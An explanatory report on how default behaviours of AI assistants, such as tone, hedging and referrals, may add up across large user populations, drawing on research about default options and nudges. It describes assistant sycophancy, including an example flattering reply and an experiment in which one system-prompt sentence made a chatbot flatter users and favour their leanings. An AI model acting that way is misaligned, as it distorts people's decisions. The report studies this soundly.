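# How Small Default Behaviours of AI Assistants Add Up Across Large User Populations

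## What is an assistant default, and how many people does it reach?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer requests made in ordinary language. An assistant default is how an assistant behaves when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. Defaults include the assistant's tone, how much doubt it expresses, when it sends people to professionals and how it tends to end its replies. The company that makes the assistant can change a default with one edit, and the change then reaches nearly everyone who uses the product.

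Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to accept a job offer with better pay but a longer commute. It might reply: "Congratulations, you've earned this! The extra pay outweighs the longer commute, so take it. Would you like me to draft your acceptance?" The same model with different defaults might reply: "The extra pay probably outweighs the longer commute, so accepting looks like the better choice, though I can't be certain. Have an employment lawyer read the contract before you sign."

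Both replies recommend the same thing for the same reason, but they differ most obviously in tone. The first is warm and a little flattering. "You've earned this" edges into sycophancy, because the assistant has no evidence that the user earned it. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts support. The second reply contains hedges (words that signal uncertainty), such as "probably" and "I can't be certain", and a referral (advice to consult someone else), here to a lawyer. The first has neither, but it ends with a closing question, an offer that invites the user to continue the conversation.

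### How this differs from a default option

Behavioural scientists use "default" more narrowly, to mean the outcome a person gets by making no active choice. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes an example. Dots are assistants that take on continuing tasks without waiting for a prompt each time. OpenAI has switched them on in advance for organisations on its Enterprise plan, so these organisations have dots without having to choose them.

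If the person with the job offer reads the cheerful reply and closes the window, they have not accepted the job. The reply's tone can only influence them by changing how they see the choice, which they still have to make. A large effect from a preselected option is therefore weak evidence about what a warm reply would do.

Some of the research does carry over. The tone setting is a default option, since a user who never opens the settings gets the standard tone, and studies of inertia are relevant to how many people will leave it unchanged. They are much less relevant to how the tone affects a decision about a job. The research applies more closely to the assistant's closing question. Once the assistant has offered to draft an acceptance, the user only has to say "yes" to get one, but has to make a new request to get a polite refusal. When an assistant acts instead of advising, the distinction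 nearly disappears. If a user tells it to book a flight without naming an airline, it has to pick one, and the user flies with that airline unless they object.

### Where a default comes from

The first layer is the specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as overridable starting points, the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI argues for writing them down mostly on grounds of predictability. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) concedes that a model could in theory work out from general principles whether a request for code calls for a long explanation or just the code, but considers it impractical to do so each time.

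OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from developers (the businesses that build on the model) rank third, followed by instructions from users and then by guidelines. The defaults that matter for this report are mostly in the lowest two levels. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. Tone and style are guidelines, which an implied request can also override. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

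So tone is among the easiest defaults to shift, and it can shift unintentionally because context and a user's history both count as hints. Two people who have never changed a setting may get slightly different tones, which makes "the default" a little less clear-cut in practice than the definition suggests. Hedging is harder to classify. Choosing "probably" over "likely" is a matter of style, but dropping the word makes the answer sound more certain.

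A specification describes how a model is meant to behave, so finding an assistant's actual default requires looking at its replies. OpenAI says it usually writes its specification zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It also lists reasons why production models fall short of the specification. Training may lag behind an update or accidentally teach something the specification forbids. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere.

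A company can then alter the default with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows that one sentence can be enough. In its experiment, people discussed decisions with a chatbot before making them. In some conversations, the system prompt included an extra sentence telling the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning and in their reasons. That sentence roughly doubled the chatbot's tilt towards arguments on the user's side. It also made the replies more flattering in all 30 decision tasks.

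The same prompt also included an instruction to keep replies to about two sentences. When Conlon and Schwardmann removed it and regenerated the chatbot's opening replies, the average length rose from 40 words to 84, but the share of considerations that favoured the user's leaning barely changed (64.3% with the instruction, 62.3% without). A company can evidently change one default without much changing another, at least in a case this simple. This means researchers can vary tone or length separately in experiments.

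The last layer is the product. ChatGPT has custom instructions, where users state standing preferences, and a memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI treats both as parts of the product outside the Model Spec, but commits to not letting customisation or personalisation in its own consumer products override anything above guideline level. A saved preference can make ChatGPT blunter or chattier, but it is not supposed to make it less objective.

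Someone who has told ChatGPT to be terse no longer gets the default tone, so a default's reach depends on how many people use these settings. OpenAI's account of the Model Spec names the features but gives no count of the people who use them, so the user totals below are best read as an upper limit on how many of a product's own users encounter any one default.

### How many people use the main assistants

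ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives that figure as the company's "collective" weekly users. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that the figure was for ChatGPT specifically, according to Rocha (2026) in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, a live report for the Portuguese newspaper Observador. The count was still about 1.2 billion in early December, when Faisal (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that roughly one weekly user in twelve was paying.

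Conlon and Schwardmann give a slightly older figure, writing that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, but the June news story they cite is about monthly users. Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) reports an estimate by the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower that the ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users in May. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once that month, so it is normally well above a weekly count of the same app.

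The weekly figure came later. In late July, Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* reported, from information shared inside the company, that ChatGPT was still just short of a billion weekly users. On 31 July OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users", but the statement quoted by CTV News did not specify whether they were weekly or monthly. By 31 August OpenAI was reporting more than a billion weekly users, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Conlon and Schwardmann's sentence was therefore true by 6 October, the date on their paper, but the source they cite does not support it.

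The numbers for other assistants are rougher. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) attributes the billion to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, but doesn't say what period it covers. Meta AI had a billion monthly users in May 2025, according to a CNBC report that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, but that figure is a year and a half old. Claude's app is much smaller, with an estimated 56 million monthly users, according to Sensor Tower data that ChannelNews carried in June 2026. That estimate leaves out people who use Claude only in a browser or through an employer's software.

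Adding these figures together would double-count the many people who use more than one assistant. But the figures also miss people who use the models through other companies' products. CTV News also quoted OpenAI as saying that its models reach more than two million businesses. When one of those businesses builds a product on a model and doesn't change its tone, customers get its default tone without opening ChatGPT.

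Much less is public about how many of these people want help with a decision. OpenAI describes users who are choosing software, planning a renovation or looking for a job, and says that ChatGPT can help them frame the decision and understand the alternatives. This description comes from an announcement about selling advertisements, written for companies that want to reach people while they are deciding. It is decent evidence that such use is common, but it doesn't show how common. Conlon and Schwardmann list financial decisions, medical guidance and legal matters among the things people bring to assistants, also without saying what share of use they make up.

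Suppose that one ChatGPT user in twenty asks for help with a decision in a given week. That fraction is invented and probably low, but it still gives 60 million people a week. The total effect of a small shift among them would depend on whether the individual effects add up or cancel.

### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on defaults comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets which version. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions, such as how to divide money with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned no chatbot, an ordinary one or the more flattering one. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a flattering chatbot may already differ from people who don't, and simply comparing the two groups would mix that difference up with the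 chatbot's effect. Companies run the same kind of experiment on their users and call it an A/B test.

Experimenters often state results in percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10% to 11% is a rise of one percentage point but also of 10%, and a headline may use either. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. With the added sentence in the prompt, the gap was 59 points. Percentage points are useful for working out totals because one percentage point of those 60 million people is 600,000, whatever the starting level.

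Many outcomes are amounts, such as money given away or hours people agree to work, so percentages don't help. Because these amounts come in different units, researchers put them on a common scale with the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread between individuals). If one group gives $5.50 on average, another gives $5.00, and individual gifts typically vary by about $2.50 around the average, then d is 0.2.

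Conlon and Schwardmann use the same scale for their main result. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When two groups with bell-shaped distributions differ by that much, the average member of the higher group is at about the 59th percentile of the lower one. The groups overlap almost entirely, so nobody could tell from one person's choice which group they had been in.

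## How strongly do default options change what people do?

Much of the field evidence on default options comes from American retirement saving. Many US employers offer a 401(k), a plan that invests a percentage of each employee's pay for retirement, and often add money of their own, called a match. Under the older arrangement, new employees must sign up to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a preset rate, usually 3% to 6% of pay, and they can change the rate or leave the plan at any time.

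*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after a large company began automatically enrolling new hires in its retirement savings plan. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37% under the old system and 86% under the new one, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review that Madrian co-wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments.

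Employees also tend to keep the preset contribution rate. Another company raised its default from 3% to 6% of pay. After 15 to 24 months, 28% of employees under the old default were saving exactly 3%, compared with 4% of those under the new one. Financial incentives seem to matter less than defaults. When an employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching contributions, participation dropped by only 8 percentage points.

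Defaults work partly because people procrastinate. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Another company required new employees to choose by a deadline whether to join its savings plan, with no default. When it later let people sign up in their own time, participation after three months was 28 percentage points lower, and it took two and a half years to reach the level that the required choice had produced in three months. So automatic enrolment was partly moving people towards something they already meant to do. A default that goes against people's intentions may have less effect.

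### From 2.6 points to 0.6

A default can greatly increase participation in a savings plan while only slightly increasing how much people save. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm where automatic enrolment raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month. The default contribution rate was only 2%, so contributions among those still employed, including the employer match, rose by just 1.6% of income.

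Choi and colleagues studied how much extra money stays in the retirement system over the long run. They used nine firms that, between 2005 and 2011, introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (the contribution rate rises by a percentage point each year unless the employee declines) or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have left the same sum at the end of the job, after withdrawals, if investments had always returned 5% a year.

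Extrapolating from people's first year, as the early papers did, gives a gain of 2.6 percentage points of income. The full calculation gives 0.6 points. For someone earning $40,000, the gain is $240 a year rather than $1,040.

Part of the gap closed because people without the default raised their contributions faster than those who were automatically enrolled. Most of the increases made through automatic escalation would have happened anyway. Choi and colleagues cite Choukhmane's work on 46 plans, where automatic enrolment stopped adding to the total contributions of workers who stayed past their first year.

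Employees were also much less likely to stick with default escalation than with default enrolment. An influential earlier estimate was that 85% of employees accept escalation, but the data behind it mostly didn't show whether contributions rose on the scheduled date. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see this, 43% of employees escalated on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Vanguard, a large plan administrator, reports acceptance of 60% or a little more. Using Vanguard's rates instead raises the average effect at the five firms with escalation by only 0.4 points.

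Many employees forfeited some or all of their employer's matching contributions when they left their jobs. At many firms the match only becomes the employee's property after several years, and between 43% and 90% of employees, depending on the firm, left within five years of being hired.

Employees also cashed out 42% of balances when they left their jobs. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without asking and post the former employee a cheque, and almost all of that money left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the average share cashed out was 9 percentage points higher among employees hired under the automatic policies.

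For the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, Beshears and colleagues start with an estimate of 2.2 points. It falls to 1.8 when they follow employees for five years, which gives those who weren't automatically enrolled time to catch up. Subtracting forfeited employer matches lowers it to 1.5, and subtracting withdrawals lowers it to 0.6. Withdrawals reduce the estimate more than the other two adjustments combined.

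Nine firms is a small sample, and Choi and colleagues say a larger, more representative one could give a quite different result. But several of their assumptions make the default look more effective. For example, they count money people moved to another retirement account as permanently saved, though some of it was probably spent later.

The withdrawals are an offset, meaning later behaviour that undoes part of a default's first effect. The long-run effect also shrinks when employees who were not enrolled at first start saving later and catch up. In this case, the enrolled employees keep their early savings, and the default has mostly changed when people start saving.

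Researchers can also miss an offset if it happens outside the accounts they study. When the UK made automatic enrolment compulsory, small employers received randomly assigned start dates, which let Beshears and colleagues compare otherwise similar workers. Each month under the policy added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so new borrowing, which pension accounts don't show, offset roughly a fifth of the new saving. Beshears and colleagues add that offsets aren't necessarily bad, since someone between jobs may badly need the cash.

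### The average over many defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people and choices in areas including health, shopping and the environment. The average effect size d was 0.68. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions, the average person under opt-out would be at about the 75th percentile of the opt-in group. For yes-or-no choices, the share of people who ended up with the option was on average 27 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in.

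These effects are large for such a simple intervention. Jachimowicz and colleagues compare them with a meta-analysis of healthy-eating nudges, which found d = 0.23. They found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average, though they warn that checks for it are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

The results vary widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect and ten showed no statistically significant effect. In the other two, people were less likely to end up with the option when it was the default. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation, by the standard measure of heterogeneity. The 27-point figure is therefore a fair summary of past experiments, but it does not reliably predict the effect of a new default.

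To explain why the effects of defaults vary, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an existing theory that defaults work through three channels: endorsement, ease and endowment. Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Endowment means that people see the default as something they already have, so switching feels like giving something up.

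Few of the original experimenters had measured whether their defaults worked through endorsement, endowment or ease. Jachimowicz and colleagues therefore trained two coders to judge, from each study's design, how much each one probably contributed. The effect size, d, was about 0.32 larger for each step up in endorsement on a scale from 0 to 2, and about 0.31 larger for defaults that involved endowment than for those that didn't. Ease made no detectable difference.

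The result for ease is hard to believe, given how many people in the retirement studies never got round to signing up. Jachimowicz and colleagues are also cautious about it, because the studies in their sample hardly varied in how difficult it was to opt out, whereas real policies do. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. The coders were also making educated guesses, and the endowment result is no longer statistically significant under a stricter method. Endorsement has better support than endowment. It also fits the retirement evidence, since Madrian and Shea thought that employees stayed with the default partly from inertia and partly because they took it for investment advice.

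### Organ donation, on paper and in hospitals

The most famous figures on defaults come from organ donation. Opt-in laws require people to register to become donors after death, while opt-out laws presume consent unless they have objected. In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein compared 11 European countries and found that average consent was about 98% in the opt-out countries and about 15% in the opt-in ones, as summarised in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024).

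But the 98% is the share of people who had not objected, which includes everyone who had never thought about it. A transplant also needs a hospital that can retrieve the organ and, in many countries, relatives who agree. To see whether switching to opt-out changed the number of donors, Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales from before their switch until 2022. The odds of donation grew by about 2.7% a year both before and after the switch. The switch itself was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a margin of error from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

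Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, instead compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. They estimated that switching added 1.2 deceased donors per million people a year, a 7% rise that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this method, Wales and Argentina gained about five per million and England lost about three, so the law may well help in some places. Neither team found a reliable rise on average.

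Güntürkün and colleagues also found that the number of living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%. If the law caused this fall, the offset came from a related behaviour that had no default. They suggest that people under opt-out assume the shortage is over. In their survey, Austrians (opt-out) were less willing than Germans (opt-in) to give an organ to a friend or a stranger, but equally willing to give one to close family.

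I would not rely on the 29% figure itself, because three of the six switches came in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants everywhere. The estimates for the three earlier switches are similar in size, but each is too imprecise to rule out no change.

 

In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) offer another explanation for the lower number of living donors: relatives may be less willing to give a kidney when one from a deceased donor is easier to get. Using data from 26 countries and changes in the supply of deceased donors' kidneys due to fatal injuries, they estimate that a scarcity of these kidneys accounts for half of the difference in living-donation rates, which are higher in opt-in countries. This explanation holds only if opt-out laws bring in more organs, which the studies of countries that switched did not reliably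 find.

The most recent analysis, *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026), covers England and the Netherlands, which both switched to opt-out consent in 2020. It reports that 40% of people in England have registered as donors and 4% have opted out. The law treats most of the remaining adults as willing, but fewer than half of their families agree to donation when hospitals ask. Consent among all the families approached fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The law may not have caused these declines, since the pandemic intervened and public opinion of the health service fell sharply. It was an unlikely cause, according to a government-commissioned evaluation.

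The Dutch government asked every adult to record a choice about organ donation and registered those who didn't reply as having "no objection". Although 58% of the population now has an entry that permits donation, consent among all potential donors, including those who had refused, stayed at about 35% from 2019 to 2025. Family consent rose from 42% to 56% over the same period, but that figure leaves out likely refusals, because many people used the occasion to register a refusal and hospitals often no longer approach their families. The number of donors rose modestly, to a peak of 360 in 2024.

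Organ donation defaults differ from retirement saving defaults in what happens after they take effect. A payroll system deducts retirement contributions every month without anyone having to agree again, but when someone registered as a donor under an opt-out law dies, their grieving family still makes its own decision about donation.

### Which channels an assistant can use

An assistant's advice is more like the donor register than the payroll system, because the user still has to act on it. The ease of accepting a default therefore matters mainly when the assistant does something or offers to. For a task like booking a flight, the retirement studies are a reasonable guide, including the offsets they found, since the user can cancel the next day.

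The other defaults seem to influence people most strongly through endorsement, meaning that people take the default as advice. A preset savings rate can only be taken as a hint, whereas people often ask an assistant for advice directly. They may also read more into the assistant's habits than the company intended. Employees can find out that everyone at the firm starts at 3%, but a user who reads "have an employment lawyer read the contract" can't easily tell whether something about this contract prompted the remark or the assistant says it about every contract. The user may reasonably assume that this contract prompted it.

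Jachimowicz and colleagues cite experiments by Tannenbaum and others in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A default's effect also depends on whether it favours a particular action. A referral does, but a warm tone mostly encourages whatever the user was already inclined to do, which differs from one user to the next.

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used a chatbot to test a classic default problem. In their experiment, 1,100 people chatted with a scripted assistant that then gave them a hypothetical choice. In one scenario, they divided a road-safety budget between cars and highways. When the chatbot described a 60/40 split as the current allocation, 51% chose it, compared with 14% when it described an even split as current. In another scenario, participants chose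 between two university jobs. Of those told they already worked at the prestigious east coast college, 70% chose it, compared with 53% of those told they worked at the other one.

These are large shifts for a change of wording, although each percentage is based on only 50 to 75 people and the job result is only just statistically significant. Pilli and Nallur also tested whether a mentally tiring conversation beforehand would strengthen the effect, and concluded that it did not. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), their companion study of 1,648 people that included the same three scenarios, reports that mental load did strengthen some biases, so that question is still open.

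The experiment is evidence about endowment much more than endorsement, because the chatbot never recommended anything. It told people "You are currently an assistant professor at College A" and let them choose whether to stay or move, which made the status quo part of their own situation. Someone who imagines a settled job may also imagine the cost of moving house, which would make staying quite sensible. An assistant rarely defines a user's situation this way in ordinary use, because users normally know where they work. It comes closer when it drafts a budget or a plan and then treats the draft as the starting point for every later change.

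In the third scenario, participants chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment. Telling them that they had inherited one of the two made no statistically significant difference, with or without the tiring conversation. The effect was only marginal in the original study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, the source of all three scenarios, so this was probably a weak case. Still, the same chatbot using the same technique moved one choice by 37 percentage points and had no detectable effect on another, and a developer could not have predicted from the wording of the scenarios which choice would move.

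## Do nudge effects survive replication and wider use?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. Default options are nudges, and so are reminders, simpler letters and messages about what other people do. An assistant's tone has more in common with the other three than with a default such as a preset savings rate. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how well nudges work.

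In January of that year, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues published *The effectiveness of nudging*, which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications. The average was d = 0.43. In July the same journal printed letters arguing that this was far too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive or significant results to get published more often than others. (A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.)

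Mertens and colleagues found some publication bias in their data. They calculated that the true average effect might be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they thought the data only partly supported severe bias and kept 0.43 as their main estimate. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied that the bias was severe according to a published guideline for the test Mertens and colleagues used. Their own correction reduced the average to 0.04, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

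The title of the first letter is easy to misread. Maier and colleagues found that, across all nudges, an average effect of zero fitted the data about as well as a non-zero average, so there was no evidence either way. The data strongly favoured an average of zero only for some groups, such as nudges that provide information. In a later blog post, *Rejoinder* (2022), Maier and colleagues said that with hindsight they would have written "No Overall Evidence" in the title, since some nudges may well work.

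### Whether the average means anything

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, thought both sides were arguing over a meaningless number. On their blog, Data Colada, they examined some of the most extreme results behind the 0.43. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% larger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told Simmons and his colleagues that it involved no nudging.

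The largest effect for reminders came from a study in which researchers texted teenagers about their bedtimes. The texts had no detectable effect on the 46 teenagers as a whole, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white students, d = 1.18. Someone planning a new reminder would learn little from averaging this result with one from a study of whether Danish students choose the vegetarian "dish of the day".

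Simmons and colleagues also doubted the corrected averages. Some nudges clearly have large effects, so the average could be zero only if others backfired just as badly. Organ donation, one of their examples, is weaker evidence than they suggest, because opt-out laws put more people on donor registers without reliably increasing the number who donate. The jump in pension plan participation under automatic enrolment would have been a better example.

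Maier and colleagues replied that a policymaker deciding whether to use more nudges in a field such as healthcare wants to know what a typical nudge achieves. That seems right for someone funding a whole programme, but knowing the typical effect helps much less with wording one letter, or one default in a specification.

### How a selection model fills in missing trials

Szaszi and colleagues got the −0.01 from a selection model, which estimates how many trials went unpublished and what the average would have been with them included. The 0.04 came partly from models of this type.

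Suppose ten published trials, all the same size, found effects of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, for an average of 0.40. If an effect must exceed 0.25 to be statistically significant in trials of this size, six of the ten are significant.

The model then estimates how often non-significant trials get published. If every trial were published, results that just missed significance should be roughly as common as results that just reached it, so a shortage of near misses suggests that researchers or journals left some unpublished. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) found such a shortage in 26 journal papers on nudges. The strongest result was just above the significance threshold in nine papers but just below it in only two.

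Suppose we estimate from the model that one in four non-significant trials gets published. Each of the four weak results in the example then represents four trials, three of them unpublished. If the 12 unpublished trials had results similar to those four, the average effect across all 22 trials would be 0.25.

This step alone cannot bring the average down to zero. Even if almost all the weak trials had gone unpublished, the average could not fall below 0.125, the average of the four weak results. A lower figure would require negative results, and none were published.

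The model infers the unpublished results by assuming that true effects follow a bell curve, which is symmetrical. The ten published results look a lot like the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. If they are, the left half must be about ten unpublished trials in which the nudge backfired, and the average over all 20 is about zero.

But the same ten results could arise if most nudges have little effect, a few have a large effect and hardly any backfire. In that case there are no negative trials to add, and the average stays between 0.25 and 0.40.

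Schimmack (2026), in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, argues that this problem affects the real data too. Of the effects that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91% are positive. Most are small, with a long tail of larger ones. We can't tell from the published results whether the negative half of the distribution is missing or never existed, so the near-zero average depends on assuming that the distribution is symmetric.

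After correcting for bias, Maier and colleagues estimate that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32 and that 21.5% of academic nudges have effects above 0.3. If true effects follow a bell curve with that spread and an average of 0.04, about one nudge in seven backfires by more than 0.3. Nudges do sometimes backfire, but it is hard to believe that their designers get the direction so badly wrong that often.

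Schimmack reanalysed the positive results with zcurve3, a method that does not assume a bell curve. After correcting for selection, Schimmack estimated that the positive effects had a mean of d = 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60), and predicted that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat. The published successes are therefore probably not just flukes, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a good deal of selection.

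The 0.37 doesn't predict what a new nudge will do, however, because it averages only nudges that worked in the intended direction. Any varied set of effects has a positive average once the negative ones are left out. In the example with ten unpublished backfires, the positive half still averages 0.40. Schimmack states that this is not the same measure as the overall average. Someone choosing a new default needs the overall average, because they don't yet know whether theirs will backfire.

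### The climate studies

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (2026), released four months before Schimmack's post, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues applied a newer version of Maier and colleagues' method to 144 estimates from 91 field studies. The studies tested ways of getting people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. Before correction, the average effect was a small benefit (d = 0.09). After correction it was zero, and the data fitted a zero average about 64 times better than a non-zero one.

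Schimmack's objection is weaker here because this result hardly depends on filling in missing trials. The method averages several models, weighted by how well they predict the data, and it gave almost all the weight to one that compares small trials with large ones. If small trials report bigger effects, that model extends the trend to an imaginary trial with no chance error and uses the effect there as its estimate of the true effect.

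However, small trials can have bigger effects for reasons other than bias. A researcher can visit 50 households in person, but will probably have to write to 50,000. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the average benefit was 0.06, and the data didn't clearly support either an effect or no effect. The 11 estimates that the dataset classes as nudges were also inconclusive, averaging 0.17 after correction with a margin of error that reached zero.

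So a typical intervention of this kind probably has a very small effect, but the evidence that the effect is exactly zero is weaker than "64 times" suggests. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.028, the uncorrected average in the largest studies, would take about 40,100 people. Fewer than half of the estimates from those studies were based on that many people.

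Reviews of meta-analyses haven't settled whether nudge effects hold up. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering incentives as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 afterwards, with a margin of error from 0.044 to 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a similar analysis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges alone, which found a corrected average effect indistinguishable from zero. It also found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work, perhaps because most of the 14 meta-analyses were of poor quality.

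### Trials with nothing missing

The published version of DellaVigna and Linos's study (2022) draws on the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government, so nobody has to guess at unpublished trials. One works with federal agencies, and the other, part of the Behavioural Insights Team, worked mostly with cities. Their 126 trials covered 23 million people and usually tested a change to a letter or an email, such as a simpler message asking members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan.

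On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. The average in the 26 journal papers was 8.7 points.

Some studies that should not have been counted inflate the journal figure. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a second post by Simmons and colleagues, traced the three largest effects behind that figure to a supermarket study of organic bananas that had no randomised control group. The fourth-largest came from Brian Wansink, whose university had found him guilty of research misconduct, and the seventh came from a study that could not separate the effect of a nudge from that of a professional chef's arrival. DellaVigna and Linos then recalculated the average as 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

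DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the original gap in effect size between journal and nudge-unit trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The median journal nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 at the nudge units. A trial that small could reliably detect only effects of about 6 percentage points or more. If a nudge's true effect is 2 points, such a trial will usually reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the result, and trials with significant results are the ones that tend to get published.

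Differences between the nudges account for most of the remaining gap. Researchers publishing in journals more often had someone speak to people in person, while the nudge units mostly wrote to them. Having academics involved didn't seem to matter, since the federal unit's trials with university researchers did no better than its other trials.

*Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for the gap, besides publication bias. In one of its trials, the Californian healthcare provider UCLA Health texted patients reminders to get a COVID-19 vaccine. After four weeks, the reminders had raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. When vaccinations anywhere in California were counted, the increase was only 1.0 point, and after eight weeks it was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. The texts had mostly changed where and when people got vaccinated,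 much as automatic enrolment mostly changes when people start saving.

Saccardo and colleagues also found that the reminders worked better on people who already seemed inclined to get vaccinated, such as those who had recently had a flu shot. An effect measured in a motivated group at one clinic over a few days can be real and still nearly disappear when an agency uses the same nudge on everyone.

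In their 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos report that the nudge units' results were skewed towards large positive effects. A bell curve therefore fitted them badly, and a model with two overlapping groups fitted much better. About 78% of trials belonged to a group with an average effect of 0.34 points, and the rest to a group averaging 5.10 points. Most effects lay between −2 and +8 points, and few trials clearly backfired.

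Schimmack therefore seems to be right about the lopsided distribution of effects, at least for this kind of nudge. But the same figures show that most nudges had almost no effect and a minority accounted for most of the average effect. These trials differ from the ones Mertens and colleagues pooled, so the proportions may not apply to those.

An average of 1.4 points can still be worth having. Hallsworth (2022), who works for the Behavioural Insights Team, points out in *Making Sense of the "Do Nudges Work?" Debate* that the units were mostly limited to cheap, light changes. The average also includes every version tested, but an agency can keep only the best one.

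People who know the published research tend to expect larger effects than nudge units find. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 academics, students and practitioners to guess the average effect of the units' nudges, and the median guess was 4 percentage points. Staff at nudge units guessed 1.95.

### Defaults and the status quo

The 1.4-point figure does not cover default options, because DellaVigna and Linos left out trials that changed a default, of which the nudge units had run only one. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they base this on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which found an average effect size of 0.68 without the bias corrections used in this dispute.

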